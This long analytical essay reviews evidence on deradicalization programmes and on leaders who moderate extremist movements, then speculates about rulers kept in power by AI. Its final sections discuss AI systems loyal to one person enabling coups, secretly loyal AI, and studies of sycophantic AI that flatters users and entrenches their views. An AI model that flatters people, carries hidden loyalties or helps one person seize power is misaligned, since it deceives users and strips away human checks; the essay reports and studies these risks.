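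Research on other kinds of violence didn't make up for the missing evidence. The review found two earlier reviews, one of mentoring and one of multi-systemic therapy, an intensive treatment that involves a young person's family and surroundings. Both reported mixed results.

The second review, *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2025), covered programmes that try to help people aged 19 or under outside the criminal justice system. The team searched 20 academic sources and 50 others for studies in English published after 2000. Twenty-nine qualified, but only one tested effectiveness.

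That study, by Kolbe in 2019, took place in an East African city. Some young people at risk of joining a violent extremist group attended a group programme, while others also received individual support at home. The odds of joining a violent group, meaning the number who joined divided by the number who didn't, were about 82 percent lower among those who had home support (odds ratio 0.181). If 20 of every 100 young people joined without home support, for example, about four would join with it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.037 to 0.896, so in this example the number joining with home support could be as low as one or as high as 18.

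Lewis and colleagues judged that this study had a serious risk of bias and drew no conclusion from it about whether programmes work. The study also measured whether people joined a movement, so even without bias it could not show that home visits help members leave. Lewis and colleagues caution that a lack of evidence doesn't mean existing programmes are ineffective or that prosecution is a better choice.

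Of the 34 studies in Basra's review of prison programmes, none was a randomised trial and at most four had any kind of control group. Authorities rarely let independent researchers in, and many programmes operate in authoritarian states that discourage criticism. Officials may also object to withholding help from dangerous people to create a control group. But without such comparisons, they don't know whether the help works.

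### The Sri Lankan study

The Tamil Tigers, or LTTE, fought from 1983 to 2009 for an independent state for Sri Lanka's Tamil minority. After defeating them, the government held about 12,000 suspected members and put most of them through a rehabilitation programme. Webber, Chernikova and colleagues (2017) present their study of the programme, *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists*, as the first empirical assessment of a deradicalization programme.

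The detainees had counselling, family visits and sport, and could take classes in subjects from mathematics to motor mechanics. According to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*, successful Tamils, including businesspeople, athletes and film stars, mentored them and showed them other ways to succeed. The mentoring follows from significance quest theory, which some of the researchers helped to develop. The centres did not accept senior leaders, because officials expected them to undermine everyone else's progress.

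Webber and colleagues first compared 490 detainees who received the full programme with 111 who received a minimal version, which Basra describes as recreation, family contact and meditation. At the beginning and end of a year, the detainees answered five questions about their support for violent extremism and 11 about shame, humiliation and feeling insignificant. Support for violent extremism fell more among those in the full programme than among those in the minimal version. The researchers attribute this to the new ways of earning significance that the full programme offered. Detainees who kept up ties with other former fighters expressed significantly more extremism.

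For the second comparison, the researchers surveyed 179 detainees after their release and 144 Tamils who had never belonged to the LTTE. The former detainees were significantly less extreme, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, gender, income and marital status.

A preliminary analysis by Kruglanski and others had found similar results. It covered a small part of the detainee population over about nine months. Support for armed struggle fell among those in the programme and did not change in a control group at one of the centres. The researchers warned that the change might not last, depending on who influenced the detainees once they were home.

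The LTTE's defeat in 2009 may have led detainees to give up on armed struggle, and it left them no armed movement to rejoin. Defeat alone can't explain the first comparison, because the detainees in the minimal programme had lost the same war. But it may still have been a condition for the programme's success. Webber and colleagues accept this, and say that deradicalization might be less effective where extremist organisations are still active.

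In 2015, only about 100 of the original 12,000 detainees were in prison for alleged links to the LTTE, which Silke and Morrison take to suggest that fewer than 1 percent had reoffended. That count would miss anyone the authorities had rearrested and already released. More importantly, the LTTE had been defeated and the army still had a strong presence in its former areas, so almost nobody could have gone back to fighting, rehabilitated or not.

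Nobody randomly assigned detainees to the two versions either. Basra reports that the comparison arose by accident from the way officials ran the programme, and Kruglanski's control group came from a single centre. If that centre had harsher guards or worse food, that could explain why the control group's attitudes improved less.

Other objections concern who the detainees were and whether they could answer honestly. In *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, a critique published by the Tamil advocacy organisation Ilankai Tamil Sangam, witnesses recall officials telling people in internment camps to declare themselves members if they had spent "even a day" with the LTTE. The government itself counted only 1,351 of the detainees as leaders or extensively involved in operations. A man whom the LTTE conscripted in the last weeks of the war may never have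 been an extremist. Including many such people would make the former detainees look moderate in the second comparison even if the programme had no effect.

Detainees who supported the LTTE had strong reasons to hide it. IRIN's *Sri Lanka* reports that former fighters had to complete rehabilitation to receive an amnesty or face terrorism charges. According to Ilankai Tamil Sangam, staff were present while detainees answered the survey. It also cites a United Nations investigation that named eight rehabilitation centres as sites of abuses such as torture and sexual violence. Satkunanathan's *The Treatment of Former Combatants in Post-War Sri Lanka* (2018) describes violations from arrest to release, based on interviews with people identified as former combatants, their families and lawyers.

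This pressure weakens the second comparison most. After release, many former detainees had to report to the authorities, who also visited some of them at home without warning. They had more to fear from an honest answer than Tamils the government had never detained, which could explain the whole difference between the two groups. In the first comparison, the pressure to lie was more equal because everyone was in detention. But people in the full programme probably spent more time with staff and had more chances to learn which answers the staff wanted.

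The researchers have replied to only some of these criticisms. Their paper acknowledges that some analysts doubt whether life in the centres was as comfortable as the government suggested. One of the researchers, Jocelyn Bélanger, later wrote that staff had treated the detainees with "dignity and respect". The critique faults the paper for not discussing the risks that detainees ran by answering. It also disputes the claim that the researchers had no affiliation with the government, citing reports that one co-author, Rohan Gunaratna, had advised the programme and that another, Malkanthi Hettiarachchi, had led it. Basra, who calls the study the most authoritative of its kind, describes the team as external, which is hard to accept if those reports are right.

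The first comparison is still better evidence than most programmes have, because it includes people who received less help. It suggests that a fuller programme can reduce the support for violence that low-ranking members of a defeated group express while in detention. It does not show whether they meant what they said, or whether the programme would work on members of a group that is still fighting.

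### Progress scores and graduate counts

Many evaluations avoid the problem of rare reoffending by measuring whether each client makes progress, as the Victorian programme does with its yearly scores.

Adrian Cherney, a social scientist at the University of Queensland, has evaluated PRISM, a programme for extremists in Australian prisons. His 2018 study is one of only two in Basra's review that included far-right prisoners. Basra draws practical lessons from it, such as that staff present PRISM to prisoners as help with disengagement and reintegration, and that involving relatives seems to work only when the family is stable. Cherney later co-wrote the 2024 Campbell review, which found no eligible study of effectiveness, so his own evaluation evidently did not meet the review's criteria.

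CREST has published a three-year case study of a Canadian programme run by the Organization for the Prevention of Violence. The organisation developed its own method of tracking clients' progress and used it to measure the effect of its own work, with funding from the Canadian government. Following the same clients for three years is better than asking them once, at the end, whether the programme helped. But without a comparison group, the study can't separate the programme's effect from changes that might have happened anyway, such as clients growing older, finding partners or losing interest in the movement. The organisation says it wants convincing data to answer sceptics, and notes that programmes without such data are at a disadvantage when they compete for funding.

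The number of people who have graduated from Nigeria's Operation Safe Corridor, a military-led programme for former members of Boko Haram, doesn't show whether the programme works. A graduate who works as a tailor in his home town and one who went back to the group after his neighbours drove him out would both be counted. Sri Lanka's programme has the same problem. It claimed to have successfully reintegrated 11,044 of 11,664 detainees by November 2012, when many had been free for only a year or so. To measure outcomes, someone independent would have to look for a random sample of graduates several years later and report how many they could not find.

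Basra argues that large, double-blind randomised trials are impossible in counterterrorism. He is right that a client will always know whether he has a mentor. But Kolbe's study and the first Sri Lankan comparison both compared more help with less, so no participant went without help. A programme with too few mentors could choose by lottery which lower-risk clients get one first, then compare them with those still waiting.

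Researchers could also measure something more common than reoffending. Contact with people still involved in terrorism is a sensible choice, because people in the memoirs who had such contact were more likely to return. If 40 percent of clients without a mentor kept up these contacts, compared with 20 percent of those with one, the same formula shows that a study would need about 80 people in each group instead of 900. Many programmes have fewer clients than that, but several together could reach the number within a few years. The interviewers should have no connection to the police, and clients would need a credible promise that their answers could not send them back to prison.

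## When leaders change course

Most studies of how people leave extremist movements don't separate leaders from couriers, guards and gunmen, although leaders do different work and have more to lose. *Terrorist Transformations* (Altier, Boyle and Horgan, 2022) uses autobiographies and in-person interviews with former terrorists to examine whether a person's role affects how likely they are to leave, and why.

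Role strain and role conflict made leaving more likely. Role strain usually means that a single role's demands are excessive or contradictory, as when a cell commander's superiors want more attacks and fewer losses. Role conflict means that two roles clash, as when a bomb maker also has a sick child at home. However, people in leadership and violent roles were less likely to leave because they had already invested more in the group and had fewer alternatives, two factors that the investment model uses to explain why members stay.

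Leaders have probably served longer than most of their followers, and they may face prosecution for more crimes. But movements presumably promote their most committed members. Some leaders may therefore stay because of that commitment, and would have stayed in the movement even at a lower rank.

### Changing the movement instead of leaving it

A leader can also cancel a bombing he objects to, whereas Ali Imron could only argue against the one in Bali. If a leader turns the whole movement away from violence, he may keep his rank, his friends and the belief that his years in it were worthwhile. The time and effort he has put into the movement, which discourage him from leaving, could even give him a reason to change it.

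*Votes and Violence* (Ashour, 2009) describes three ways an armed Islamist group can change. It can stop using violence, declare violence illegitimate, or disband its armed units without a split or mutiny. Ashour calls all three de-radicalization, though other researchers call the first disengagement. None requires the group to accept democracy.

Disbanding a movement's armed wing can be dangerous for those who attempt it. *A World Without Jihad* (Ashour, 2008), a doctoral thesis, describes three attempts by Egypt's Muslim Brothers. In 1951 their new leader, Hassan al-Hudaybi, whom rivals were already challenging, decided to dismantle the armed wing. Assassins killed the commander in charge of the work. The leadership settled for reforming the wing, but soon lost control of the new version too. A second attempt in 1964 also failed, and the leaders succeeded only on the third, between 1969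 and 1973.

Ashour argues that success depends on four conditions: leaders whom members revere, state repression, discussion within the group and with outsiders, and inducements such as releasing prisoners. He found all four together only in the third attempt. The first condition is hard to test because the clearest sign that members revere their leaders is that they obey them, and obedience is also what the condition is meant to explain.

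### Egypt's Islamic Group

The Islamic Group was Egypt's largest armed Islamist movement in the 1980s and 1990s. It helped assassinate President Anwar Sadat in 1981 and fought a low-level insurgency against his successor, Hosni Mubarak, from 1992. In July 1997 its imprisoned senior leaders declared a ceasefire, which surprised officials and many of their own commanders. The Jamestown Foundation's *Egyptian Gama’a al-Islamiyya’s Public Relations Campaign* implicates the group in a massacre of tourists at Luxor that November. But Ashour, writing in 2008, knew of no armed operation since 1999. By then the leaders had disbanded the armed wing and written about 25 books to justify their new position.

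Violence had failed. Karam Zuhdi, one of the leaders, told members that they had started fighting in the early 1990s to free 2,000 prisoners, and that by the middle of the decade the state held 20,000. Former prisoners described regular beatings, tuberculosis and four years in solitary cells. Mamdouh Yusuf, a former head of the military wing, reasoned that God would not have let this happen to people on his side, so something had to be wrong with the theology.

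The leaders also feared losing their followers. In Algeria, the leaders of a similar movement had lost control of its armed factions, and the Egyptians said they were afraid of the same thing happening to them. Egypt's prisons were so full that officials put members of the group in cells with Takfiris, who regard whole Muslim communities as unbelievers. The leaders worried that this harsher doctrine would appeal to men living in such conditions.

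Some of the leaders' fellow prisoners were secular liberals. One of them, the democracy activist Saad Eddine Ibrahim, recalled that the leaders first asked him why his detention had caused an international outcry when the detention of thousands of Islamists had not. They then debated democracy and human rights. Ibrahim was not imprisoned until 2000, so he can't have influenced the ceasefire. But Ashour sees signs of these debates in the group's later books, which favour dialogue between cultures, though the leaders never acknowledged any influence.

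Repression usually makes groups more radical, according to the Carnegie Endowment's (2009) summary of a talk by Ashour, which gives the Islamic Group as the main exception. Even there, Ashour thinks repression helped radicalise the group in the early 1980s, and it later delayed the ceasefire. Usama Hafiz, one of the less violent leaders, at first rejected the ceasefire because conditions in his prison were so bad. Yusuf, who had kidney failure and could get no treatment, thought his men would see accepting it as weakness or even betrayal.

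Al-Jihad, Egypt's second-largest armed group, had members in the same prisons and suffered the same treatment, but took about ten years longer to change. It was a secret society with more than seven major factions in prison and no leader whom all of them accepted. Salih Jahin, who led one faction, supported a ceasefire from 1997 but could not order the others to follow. Most factions changed course only in 2007, when Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, a former commander whose books jihadists revered, wrote a new book rejecting his old views. The difference between the two groups is good evidence that repression alone was not enough to make them change.

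The Islamic Group's leaders could persuade their members when outsiders could not. At least 14 earlier attempts to reduce the violence had failed, including several by scholars from al-Azhar, Egypt's most prestigious Islamic institution. Members rejected the scholars' arguments but accepted much the same ones from their own leaders. Yusuf said he trusted the leaders "because we know their history". At first he was not convinced at all and complied only because it was an order.

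Over ten months in 2002 the leaders toured the prisons, lectured up to 2,000 members at a time and then answered questions in the cells and corridors. They had less control over colleagues abroad. In 1998 Rifa'i Taha, who headed the group's council outside Egypt, signed Osama bin Laden's declaration of a front against "Jews and Crusaders". The leaders in prison made him withdraw within a week and replaced him. Three other well-known figures left the group rather than accept the ceasefire, and one of them later announced that he and another had joined al-Qaeda.

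Rewards from the state came too late to have caused the ceasefire, unless the leaders expected them. Officials had not negotiated it and at first distrusted it. Beatings began to stop in 1998, and family visits gradually resumed from around 1999. The government did not begin to help the leaders spread their message until December 2001, after the September 11 attacks. It released Zuhdi in 2003. An anonymous official said that 2,000 members were still in detention by April 2006, down from 15,000. According to the Washington Institute, the policy was mainly to co-opt the leaders and leave them to control their followers.

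The state therefore needed the leaders too. It tortured them but did not execute them, even after the group tried to kill Mubarak in 1995. A former Islamist leader close to the group told Ashour that the state kept them alive deliberately, and asked who else would "order the grassroots to lay down arms".

The leaders gave up violence, their armed wing and much of their old doctrine, but kept their authority and, when Ashour wrote, their rejection of democracy. It is harder to say whether they had changed their minds about violence itself. They argued, among other things, that jihad is only a means, and that Islam forbids it when it does more harm than good. Someone could accept that and fight again when the odds improved. Their books went further, criticising al-Qaeda and the idea of a clash of civilisations, but the leaders wrote them as prisoners, and the state helped to publish them. MERIP's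 *What Does the Gamaa Islamiyya Want Now?* (2010) describes how "repentant terrorists" admitted their errors on Egyptian television, where people were unlikely to defend the old doctrine. Ashour's interviewees were mostly militants and security officers, and both groups had reasons to call the process a success.

### From al-Qaeda to the Syrian presidency

Ahmed al-Sharaa changed his movement while he was still winning followers and territory. According to CNN's *Ahmed al-Sharaa Fast Facts* (2026), he went to Iraq in 2003 to fight the Americans, who captured him in 2005. After his release in 2011 he returned to Syria with the backing of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the future leader of ISIS, and led Jabhat al-Nusra, which became al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. In 2013 he refused to let Baghdadi absorb al-Nusra. The group broke with al-Qaeda in 2016 and became Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) in 2017. HTS led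 the offensive that drove out President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and al-Sharaa became interim president the following month.

Since then al-Sharaa has depended heavily on foreign governments. The United States withdrew its $10 million bounty on him after he met American delegates, and in May 2025 President Trump announced the end of decades-old sanctions on Syria. Al-Sharaa visited the White House in November 2025, and a day later his information minister said Syria had joined the coalition against ISIS. In a July 2026 interview reported in *Sirijski predsjednik Sharaa pozdravio ulogu turskog predsjednika u ukidanju američkih sankcija* (Chouiref and Abushamala, 2026), he thanked Turkey and Saudi Arabia for persuading Trump to lift the sanctions. Syria was still on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism at the time. Al-Sharaa said his government had promised not to shelter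 terrorists or let weapons and money pass through the country.

These rewards can't easily explain the break with al-Qaeda, which came more than eight years before the bounty was lifted. Al-Sharaa probably made the break because the al-Qaeda name made it harder to work with other Syrian rebels and gave foreign powers a reason to bomb him.

Ahmed al-Sharaa gave up the alliance with al-Qaeda, and in December 2024 he dropped the name he had fought under, Abu Mohammad al-Jolani. Unlike the Islamic Group's leaders, he did not give up force, and he used it to win power. He also kept his command. Whether he left an extremist movement depends on whether Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) was still extremist by 2024, and on whether becoming president counts as leaving.

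People who think al-Sharaa's beliefs changed can point to how early he broke with al-Qaeda and to the equal rights promised to Kurds in his March 2025 agreement with the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces. Those who doubt it can reply that each step also made him more powerful. On the day Assad fell, he called it a victory "for the entire Islamic nation". In March 2025, fighters aligned with his government killed large numbers of Alawite civilians on the Syrian coast. The agreement with the Kurds did not bring lasting peace. Mesazhi's *Presidenti sirian takon në Damask udhëheqësit e BE-së* reports several days of fighting in two districts of Aleppo, which caused casualties and drove out thousands of people. Avaz's *Al Šara nakon primirja s Kurdima* describes a ceasefire with the Kurds that al-Sharaa said would begin a new era.

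The killings of Alawites could mean that Ahmed al-Sharaa still shared the killers' hatred or that he could not control them, and outsiders can't easily tell which. He may also never have cared much about al-Qaeda's global war. Shortly before Assad's government fell, he said in an interview that HTS aimed to overthrow it. If that had always been his main goal, he may have changed his allies and methods more than his beliefs.

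Al-Sharaa's public statements can't show whether he has really become more moderate, because he has so much to gain from sounding moderate. His actions are better evidence when moderation would go against his interests. In September 2026 he said that the next five years should ensure that power in Syria does not rest with one person, according to the state news agency report *الرئيس الشرع* (alshahma, 2026). Giving up power at the end of that period would be stronger evidence than the statement. He was still president on 11 November 2026, and *الرئيس الشرع يلتقي أمير قطر في أنطاليا* (Hassan, 2026) reports his meeting with the emir of Qatar at a climate conference in Turkey.

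### Does power make people stop listening?

A leader can only respond to bad news or good advice if he takes it in. Psychologists have studied whether power makes this harder.

See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, first surveyed 208 professionals who were about to start a business degree. Each rated their own power at work, and about four co-workers rated how open that person was to advice. Co-workers rated more powerful people as slightly less open to advice (standardised coefficient −0.12). Both scales had six points, and people at the top of the power scale scored only about a quarter of a point lower on openness than people at the bottom. The simple correlation (−0.09) was too small to distinguish from chance, and the effect became clear only after the researchers adjusted for sex, time spent working together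 and how good a leader the person seemed.

In the second study, 63 students guessed the tuition fees at seven universities. They then saw what were presented as another student's guesses, but were actually the correct fees rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, and could change their own. On average they moved 45 percent of the way towards the advice. For each extra point of self-rated power on a seven-point scale, they moved about six percentage points less (standardised coefficient −0.32). Powerful people seemed to take less advice because they were more confident in their first guess. In two further experiments, the researchers manipulated how powerful people felt and again found that power reduced advice taking, with raw coefficients of −0.05 and −0.03. In the last experiment, the more powerful participants also gave less accurate final answers.

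*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) reports much larger effects. In one experiment, 107 students guessed people's weight from photographs, then wrote a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or a trip to the supermarket. They then guessed again after receiving good advice. Students who had written about having power ignored the advice completely in 66 percent of their judgements, compared with 34 percent for those who wrote about the supermarket and 26 percent for those who wrote about being powerless. In a second experiment, 132 students guessed how much money was in a jar. The powerless group moved 63 percent of the way towards the advice and the powerful group only 14 percent. Powerful students ignored experienced advisers about as often as inexperienced ones.

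It is surprising that a few sentences of writing could have such a large effect when real differences in power at work had such a small one. Another reason for caution is that Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The results of See and colleagues are a safer guide, and they suggest that power makes people somewhat less willing to listen.

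Laboratory power differs from political power. The students felt powerful for a few minutes, answered questions with correct answers, and received honest advice from someone with nothing to fear from them. A ruler may hold power for decades, and his advisers may tell him what he wants to hear. Tost, Gino and Larrick report in *When Power Makes Others Speechless* that formal leaders who feel powerful dominate discussion, so their teams communicate less and perform worse. The same caution applies to that study, but if it is right, laboratory tests in which everyone receives the advice will underestimate the problem.

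Changing an ideology is also very different from revising a guess about tuition fees. See and colleagues distinguish factual judgements from attitudes, which people often adjust because of social pressure. And a political leader with great power over some people may depend heavily on others. The Islamic Group's leaders could command thousands of men, but other people decided when the leaders would next see their own families.

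### The people the leaders depended on

Much of the pressure in both cases came from people whom the leaders needed or could not escape.

| | Islamic Group | Al-Sharaa |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | Might split or ignore the ceasefire | Had to stay united through changes of name and ally |
| Rivals | Takfiris who might win over prisoners | ISIS, which competed for fighters |
| Allies | Leaders abroad, who could pay for and order attacks | Other rebel groups, whose help he needed against Assad |
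| Captors | Controlled food, visits, torture and release | Held him from 2005, before he led a movement |
| Patrons | No clear role | Could lift sanctions, invest and recognise his government |

Al-Sharaa went straight back to war after leaving detention, whereas the Islamic Group's leaders changed course in prison. Those leaders had an organisation to save, and their captors could eventually offer to release its members.

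Rivals matter partly because followers can join them. If the Islamic Group's leaders had not needed their members, they would have had little reason to care what Takfiris told those members in prison. A ruler who could replace his followers with AI systems would have less to fear from rivals who might recruit them, although an armed rival could still attack him.

Patrons can demand visible changes in behaviour, such as joining a coalition or closing a border to weapons. They have much less influence over what a leader believes, and their influence lasts only as long as he needs what they offer.

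Some of the pressure on leaders came from seeing that their methods had failed, which even a leader with no followers to lose could notice. The Islamic Group's leaders could see that their campaign had produced ten times as many prisoners as it was meant to free, and Yusuf concluded that God was not on his side. But the Islamic Group's leaders recognized their failure while they were in prison and losing, and the experiments give some reason to think that a leader who felt secure would be slower to recognize it.

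## Which pressures would reach a ruler kept in power by AI

The leaders of Egypt's Islamic Group needed their followers, and al-Sharaa needed allies and foreign governments, but a ruler with sufficiently advanced AI might need almost nobody. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators now rely on soldiers, officials and workers, and that AI systems loyal to one person could replace them all. The ruler could then discard even the allies who had helped him take power. Strikes would achieve little, because machines could do the strikers' work.

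An AI-insulated ruler needs few people's cooperation because AI runs his armed force, administration and economy. No such ruler exists, and the scenario requires AI far more capable than anything available when Davidson and colleagues wrote. No study of people leaving extremist movements has tested the scenario, so predictions have to rely on what happened to people who depended on others.

Unlike most members, a ruler can disengage without giving up his position, by ending the persecution or war that his ideology justified.

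### What AI could shield a ruler from

AI could make a ruler less dependent on other people's cooperation, and it could shield him from unwelcome information and from the consequences of failure. Any one of these could happen without the others.

The need for cooperation is the clearest case. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar pointed out that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a company like Amazon needs many willing helpers, which limits how extreme the project can be. She expects AI to remove that limit. But a ruler may still depend on more people than he realises. Davidson and colleagues also warn of secret loyalties, where someone builds an AI system to serve a hidden master. Unless the ruler can exclude this possibility, he has to trust the engineers who built his systems, much as dictators now have to trust their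 generals.

A ruler may be well informed without needing anyone, or hear only praise from generals he depends on entirely. He may also want the truth about some things and not others. *Alignment to Evil* (2026), a blog post by Tetraspace about authoritarians and advanced AI, gives Stalin as an example. Stalin favoured the agronomist Trofim Lysenko over the geneticists and failed to increase agricultural production, but he also hired nuclear physicists and got an atomic bomb.

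Failure usually threatens a ruler because of how other people respond. After a bad harvest, hungry soldiers may mutiny, but robot soldiers would not need food. Foreign armies are harder to escape. Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, observe that internal protest did not overthrow history's most totalitarian regimes. Foreign invasions ended the rule of the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, while Stalin and Mao stayed in power until they died. However, future weapons may favour defenders so strongly that a small regime could hold off much larger powers. North Korea already deters intervention by threatening to do enormous damage.

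### Failure and disappointing comrades

With capable systems planning his campaigns, a ruler kept in power by AI would probably fail less often than the Islamic Group's leaders, and he would suffer less when he did. Even rulers without this protection can be slow to accept defeat. Althaus and colleagues cite Japan's government in 1945, which fought on after losing its navy, its air force and Hiroshima, and surrendered only after a second atomic bomb.

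A ruler can defeat all his enemies and still fail to achieve some of his aims. Suppose he promises that the nation will live in harmony once it is rid of a hated minority. Ten years after he drives the minority out, people quarrel as much as before. He can no longer blame the minority, so he must either doubt his doctrine or find another enemy.

Extremist movements have often found another enemy. Althaus and colleagues describe "purity spirals", in which members compete to prove their commitment and treat more and more people as enemies, as in Mao's Cultural Revolution. A ruler without comrades has nobody to compete with, so he might find it easier than a revolutionary committee would to declare the struggle over.

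Disappointment with comrades and leaders, one of the main reasons for leaving in the memoirs, would almost disappear. The ruler has no leader above him, and his AI systems don't get drunk or steal from the cause, as human comrades sometimes do. Even before they replace his colleagues, he can dismiss anyone he despises, whereas an ordinary member has to put up with such people or leave. This pressure would remain if several people ruled together, since each could come to despise the others.

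### Family, tiredness and age

A ruler who doesn't need his family's labour may still want their affection. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), an essay about what dictators would do if AI freed them from the need to keep power, points out that Putin and Xi Jinping have friends and almost certainly people they love.

The relatives who helped other extremists leave could usually offer them a life outside the movement. If the ruler controls the whole country, a relative such as his daughter cannot offer him that. She also depends on him for her safety, so she may never tell him what she thinks of the persecution. A family that shares his ideology would encourage him to continue. He would probably keep his ties to people outside the movement, but they would have less effect on him. This is little better than a guess, because so much depends on the people involved.

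AI systems could spare the ruler most causes of burnout by doing most of the work and all of the killing, out of his sight. If he grew tired anyway, he could delegate more. When an exhausted courier goes home, the movement loses his work, but AI systems could continue the persecution while an exhausted ruler rested.

The effect of ageing is harder to predict because it combines several changes. Declining energy would matter little to a ruler whose AI systems do the work, and medicine might eventually prevent the decline. A child could still give him other things to care about. He would also gain experience, and other causes of change would have more time to affect him. But time alone doesn't guarantee change, since the veterans of al-Muhajiroun mostly stayed in the group as they grew older.

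### Punishment, alternatives and contact

Nobody in the ruler's own country could punish him. A stronger foreign power might, unless defence has become easy. He may still fear divine punishment if he believes in it.

Fear of punishment is also an exit barrier. A ruler who has killed thousands may expect a trial or a lynching if he gives up power, and each new victim makes this more likely. But he could change his policy without giving up power, and AI would make this easier because loyal AI systems would not mutiny or form a splinter group, as human fighters might.

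Better alternatives would put much less pressure on a ruler who has everything, because he would have little to gain by leaving. In the investment model, a ruler with invented scores of 8 for satisfaction, 1 for alternatives and 9 for investments would have a commitment of 16 (8 − 1 + 9), compared with 10 for the unhappy veteran in the earlier example. Even a perfect alternative, scored at 10, would still leave his commitment at 7.

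In the model, a person has to leave to enjoy the alternative, but this may not be true of a ruler. He could lose interest in the cause and pursue other interests while staying in power. Foreign governments could offer him recognition or trade, as they did with al-Sharaa, but an economy run by AI might need little from abroad.

Unexpected kindness from the hated group would seldom reach a ruler kept in power by AI, because he rarely needs help and can have the group moved out of sight or killed. Kindness from someone in his power would also be less persuasive than kindness from a neighbour, because he could attribute it to fear. He might still read the group's books or ask to meet its members, but only if he wanted to.

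The table below assumes that such a ruler exists. The confidence levels are judgements, not measurements.

| Pressure | What it depends on | Likely change | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of the strategy | Seeing the failure and paying for it | Weakens, but persists where force can't achieve the aim | Medium |
| Disappointment with comrades | Having comrades who can let him down | Nearly vanishes, unless several people rule together | High |
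| Outside ties | People he loves who disagree and dare to say so | Persists, but weaker | Low |
| Burnout | Danger, overwork, secrecy or guilt | Nearly vanishes | Medium |
| Ageing | Less energy, new obligations, more experience | Weakens | Low |
| Fear of punishment | Someone able to punish him | Vanishes at home and weakens abroad, but grows as a reason not to give up power | Medium |
| Better alternatives | Something he can have only by changing course | Weakens | Medium |
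| Contact with the hated group | Meeting its members freely, or needing their help | Nearly vanishes, unless he seeks it | Medium |

### Would a fanatic want to know better?

Some people hope that advanced AI could improve a bad ruler. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. An AI built this way might refuse to carry out a persecution that its ruler would oppose if he understood it better.

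Althaus and colleagues doubt that this would work for fanatics, whom they define by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a willingness to use any means. They argue that many fanatics want most of all to see their beliefs proved right, and try to change facts that contradict those beliefs. Yigal Amir, who assassinated Israel's prime minister in 1995, apparently acted partly to make predictions in the Torah come true.

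The proposal also assumes that people think they should change their minds when they learn more. Someone who believes that God has already revealed the whole truth may regard any change in his beliefs as heresy. He may say he wants to be more devout and less prone to doubt, and an AI system that helped him become that person would make him worse.

Althaus and colleagues imagine a theocrat who acquires superintelligent AI in 2040. He has had thousands of people tortured and executed. To accept that his beliefs are false, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. An AI system that cared about his happiness might spare him this and reshape the world to fit his beliefs.

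Several objections appear in the essay on Putin and the discussion below it. Its author thinks nearly everyone with an intact mind prefers true beliefs to false ones, at least about things that matter, because true beliefs are so useful. A zealot could keep believing in hell after learning everything there is to know, but only through extraordinary stubbornness. The author also suspects that full-blown fanatics seldom hold power, because competition for high office weeds out damaged minds.

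The last claim is hard to accept. Althaus and colleagues count ideological fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Their classifications are debatable, and some perpetrators may have been opportunists. But it would be strange if none of the rulers responsible believed what they said.

The claim about true beliefs is stronger, though one commenter found a gap in it. A man may first want sinners to burn because God wants it. After many years, their burning may have become part of his idea of a just world, and he could keep that idea even if he lost his faith. Another commenter suggested that a sadist wants the pleasant feeling of power more than the power itself, and might accept the feeling without any victims.

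Former extremists are some evidence against the pessimists. While Carter was learning to hate in a white supremacist compound, he would probably have said he wanted to be more committed, but years later he had changed his mind completely. A believer's stated hopes for himself are therefore a poor guide to how he will change. Althaus and colleagues accept that many fanatics can eventually reform.

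But people like Carter changed after leaving a group, often with help from others, so their cases are weak evidence of what a believer would conclude from information alone. An AI system that asked a young Carter about his ideals and then arranged the world to match them would have missed the views he came to hold later.

### Flattering and candid advisers

Whether bad news reaches a ruler would depend largely on the AI systems that advise him. Many AI systems tend to flatter their users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 internet forum posts in which readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

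The researchers then ran two experiments on how flattery affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which most forum readers thought they were wrong, and read an AI response that either supported them or agreed with the readers. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model set up either to flatter them or not.

Participants with the flattering AI rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined quarrel and one point in the real one. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about one and a half points in the imagined quarrel and half a point in the real one. Even so, they rated the flattering responses as better, trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. The effect may be partly due to the flattering AI mentioning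 the other person's point of view less often.

These quarrels were minor, no participant had a ruler's power, and Cheng and colleagues measured intentions rather than actions. But the effect did not depend much on personality or attitudes to AI. Rulers may be more vulnerable than most people, since power seems to make people somewhat less open to advice. A ruler could also spend years with the same AI adviser and have it altered whenever it annoyed him.

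The same experiments give some reason for hope. They compared flattering AI with candid AI, so candid responses may account for part of the difference by making people more willing to apologise. A courtier who brings a ruler bad news risks his post or his life, but an AI system has no career to protect and could report the same casualty figures every morning. It might also know the ruler's scriptures better than any cleric and be able to discuss them with him at any hour.

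The ruler would have to choose such an adviser and keep it, but people in the experiments preferred a flattering one. He could dismiss its advice as the result of enemy tampering, or retrain it, which would be even easier than firing a minister.

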